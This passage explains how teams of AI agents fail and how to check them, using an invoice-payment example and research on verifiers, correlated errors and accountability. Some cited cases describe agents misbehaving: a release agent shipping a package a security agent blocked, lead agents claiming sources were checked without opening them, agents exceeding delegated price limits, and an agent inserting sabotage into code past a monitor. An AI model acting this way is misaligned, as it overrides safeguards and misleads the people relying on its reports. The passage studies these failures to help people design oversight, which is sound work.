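| One orchestrator with several subagents | The orchestrator receives reports that agree and forwards the batch | It compares a sample with the scans, or asks why a batch with poor scans has no exceptions |
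| Peers that discuss the answer | Two agents read 5,000 and one reads 2,300, then gives in | Any disagreement sends the invoice to a clerk |
| A separate reviewer | A reviewer with only the table approves the line; one that reads the scan for itself may find the error | The reviewer gets the scan before it sees the amount, and can block the payment |

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes similar failures among agents that estimated the probability of future events. In one chain, later agents settled on a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier agents had any real evidence. In a group of peers that criticised each other's forecasts, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. Agents that had to reach a consensus drifted to the midpoint between their estimates. A midpoint can be a sensible forecast, but for the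 July invoice it would be 3,650, an amount that nobody charged. Each failure is a single case, so these examples show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

An orchestrator sees more of the work than any agent in a chain, but it too can supervise only a limited number of agents. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a central orchestrator can become a bottleneck and everything stops if it fails. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes an extreme case from a programming test. The main agent waited until 17.5 minutes into a 40-minute run, then started 20 subagents within 11 seconds. Eighteen were still working when time ran out, and the system aborted them.

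A separate reviewer helps most when it looks at evidence that the other agents didn't use. It also needs the power to stop the work. In a test reported in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), a security agent marked a malicious software package "BLOCK", but the release agent shipped it anyway.

### Why teams of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the standard account of such failures. It covers seven software frameworks for teams of agents. Experts read 150 recordings to develop a list of 14 types of failure, and they agreed closely on how to apply it (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). A language model then helped apply the list to more than 1,600 recordings.

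| Category | Share of failures | Most common failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%); not knowing when to stop (12.4%); disobeying the task description (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against its own reasoning (13.2%); drifting away from the task (7.4%); not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%); checking too little or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

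Like the figures for the Reddit complaints, the table's figures are shares of the failures found, not failure rates. Several of these failures, such as repeating a step, can also happen to an agent working alone, so the table doesn't measure how much harm teamwork does.

Many of the teams already had a verifier, but it often checked only superficial features. When one team wrote a chess program, the verifier checked that the code compiled but not whether the program followed the rules of chess. Confirming that an invoice table has 400 lines and no empty cells is a similarly superficial check.

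Shekkizhar and colleagues used much newer models than that study did, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in more than 2,500 runs. Their agents worked for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller, and each had private documents and tools. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but the researchers found no run in which an agent, on its own initiative, checked another agent's factual claim against a source. One lead agent accepted website text that another agent had quoted, and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the pages.

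Mistaken reports of failure spread the same way. When one agent wrongly reported that it had no access to a source, the others accepted this and none tried again. Lead agents also submitted their work before colleagues had replied, and did so more often in larger teams. They sometimes described a document as "not provided" when they had never asked the agent that held it.

Checks took place only where the set-up required them, for example through a program that compared two results and rejected them if they differed. A company that wants its orchestrator to check the extraction subagent's work should therefore build the check into the process rather than rely on the orchestrator to do it unprompted.

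The two studies can't show whether teams fail less often than they did in 2025. Their settings differ, and Shekkizhar and colleagues make claims only about which failures occur, because they relied on automated analysis for much of the sorting and it may have missed some failures.

### How instructions lose their limits

In the newer study, delegating agents often dropped, narrowed or widened the limits they were supposed to pass on, such as a maximum price or a required approval. Other agents then took actions that nobody had authorised.

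The same could happen to the manager's instructions. She tells the orchestrator to accept invoices that differ from the order by no more than 2 per cent. The orchestrator tells the matching subagent to "allow small differences", and the subagent, which has no way to know that the manager set a limit, accepts an invoice that is 6 per cent too high.

Even a low rate of loss adds up across items and handovers. The manager's brief had nine items. If each item has a 95 per cent chance of being passed on unchanged at each handover, and the losses are independent, the whole brief will be intact after one handover 63 per cent of the time and after two handovers 40 per cent of the time.

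She can avoid most of this by having the orchestrator attach her original wording to every subtask it affects, so that no agent works from a paraphrase of a paraphrase. If the payment program also enforces the 2 per cent limit, the limit will hold however the orchestrator phrases it.

### Checking how well an agent supervises

When A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A often can't watch C directly. C may belong to another company, or there may be too many agents like C for A to watch. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C and send A a signed report, for example that a subtask is complete with a quality score of 0.87. A would then monitor how well B monitors C. They suggest an independent party could certify B's methods.

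A signature proves who sent a report and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the score is right. B could sign a careless assessment as easily as a thorough one, so the manager has to test the assessment itself.

Suppose the orchestrator has approved 365 lines of the table, and 4 of them are wrong. If she compares 60 approved lines with the invoices, she has only about an even chance of finding any of the four. She will learn more by planting 20 errors before the orchestrator's review, as she did to test her clerk. She should also look at some lines it rejected, because an orchestrator that rejects good work wastes her clerks' time.

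On ten Cate's scale, supervising others is the highest level, above working without supervision. A trainee who does a procedure well has not yet shown that she can judge someone else doing it. Similarly, an orchestrator's good results on its own tasks are weak evidence that it can supervise other agents, yet it usually starts supervising them as soon as someone installs it.

Anthropic's Project Vend shows how badly one agent can supervise another. In 2025, the company let an agent called Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The first version lost money, partly because it gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, an agent called Seymour Cash acted as chief executive, with the job of setting targets and keeping Claudius from giving money away.

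Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which offset the savings from reduced discounts. On some nights, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" instead of running the business.

The shop did begin to make money, but Anthropic had also introduced newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, and thought the improvement may have come in spite of the chief executive, Cash. It gave more credit to procedures, such as making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before promising anything to a customer. This is one shop without a comparison group. Still, Cash would have looked successful to anyone judging it by the number of discounts, so a delegator should judge a supervising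 agent by the result it is there to protect, here the shop's profit.

### What an imperfect check achieves

A verifier can be useful even if it makes many mistakes. Suppose 5 per cent of the lines in the invoice table are wrong, and a verifier accepts 20 per cent of wrong lines and rejects 5 per cent of right ones. In a batch of 400, this happens:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
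| Right lines | 361 | 19 | 380 |
| Wrong lines | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 365 | 35 | 400 |

Of the 365 accepted lines, 4 are wrong, or about 1.1 per cent. One mediocre check has removed four-fifths of the errors. But more than half of the rejected lines are right, so whoever handles them should not assume they are wrong.

Zhao and colleagues give a general formula. Let ε be the share of wrong work, a the chance that the verifier accepts wrong work, r the chance that it rejects right work, and t the number of checks that a piece of work must pass. The share of accepted work that is wrong is

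q = ε aᵗ / (ε aᵗ + (1 − ε)(1 − r)ᵗ)

The example gives these results if the agent redoes rejected work until it passes. The last column is for a chain of 20 steps, each of which depends on the one before it.

| Checks per step | Attempts per accepted step | Accepted steps that are wrong | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% | 36% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.1% | 80% |
| 2 | 1.16 | 0.23% | 95% |
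| 3 | 1.23 | 0.05% | 99% |

A check helps only if the verifier accepts wrong work less often than right work. A verifier that approves 95 per cent of both does not change the share of errors in the work that passes, however many times it runs.

Someone also has to act on the verifier's warnings. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to notice sabotage that an agent had put into their code. When a monitor warned them, 56 per cent still accepted the malicious code.

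### When verifiers make the same mistakes

The rows for two and three checks assume that the checks are independent, meaning that a wrong line missed by the first verifier is no more likely than any other wrong line to be missed by the second. Copies of one model rarely meet this assumption because they tend to misread the same invoices.

Suppose 3 of the 20 wrong lines look right to every copy of the model, and each check misses about one of the other 17 by chance. The first check lets through 4 wrong lines, as before. If the checks were independent, a second would leave 0.8 wrong lines on average. Here it leaves about 3, because it can catch only the line that the first check missed by chance. A tenth check would still leave 3. Each extra check also rejects more of the right lines.

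Tests of models support this concern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when from different companies.

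*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it. Both studies used test questions rather than long agent tasks, and models have since changed, so the manager can't tell from the 60 per cent how often two agents will misread the same invoice.

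Zhao and colleagues' more general version of the formula doesn't assume that verifiers miss errors independently. It uses the share of work that is wrong and still passes every check, which she can estimate herself by planting errors. If each of two verifiers misses 20 of 100 planted errors, and their misses are independent, about 4 errors should get past both. If 15 do, the second verifier adds very little, because it catches only 5 of the 20 errors the first one missed.

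Using a model from another company may help somewhat, but a different kind of evidence should help more. The delivery note for the July order would show that the supplier sent less than usual, and a program could compare the quantities without reading the invoice. A clerk who reads the scan before seeing the agent's figure also makes mistakes, but probably on different invoices.

### Who answers for the result

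The manager stays accountable for the payments, no matter how many agents handle them. Under the chain of liability that Tomašev and colleagues propose, A has to check both B's own work and whether B properly verified C's work. If C belongs to another company, B's owner may be able to recover the loss from C's owner under their contract.

In a long chain, the rule can fail in practice. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that a user can reasonably be expected to audit an agent many handovers away, and warn of an accountability vacuum in which nobody can trace a failure to anyone. They also warn against a "moral crumple zone", in which a company puts a person into the process to take the blame even though she has no real control over the outcome. A manager who has to approve the work of 30 agents but has time to check only three is in that position. The director who chose to give her 30 agents should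 answer for that decision.

To find out what went wrong, both need a record of who delegated what to whom, with the instructions and limits each agent received. For the July invoice, the record should show that the extraction subagent entered 5,000, which agent approved the line, whether that agent opened the scan, and who released the payment.
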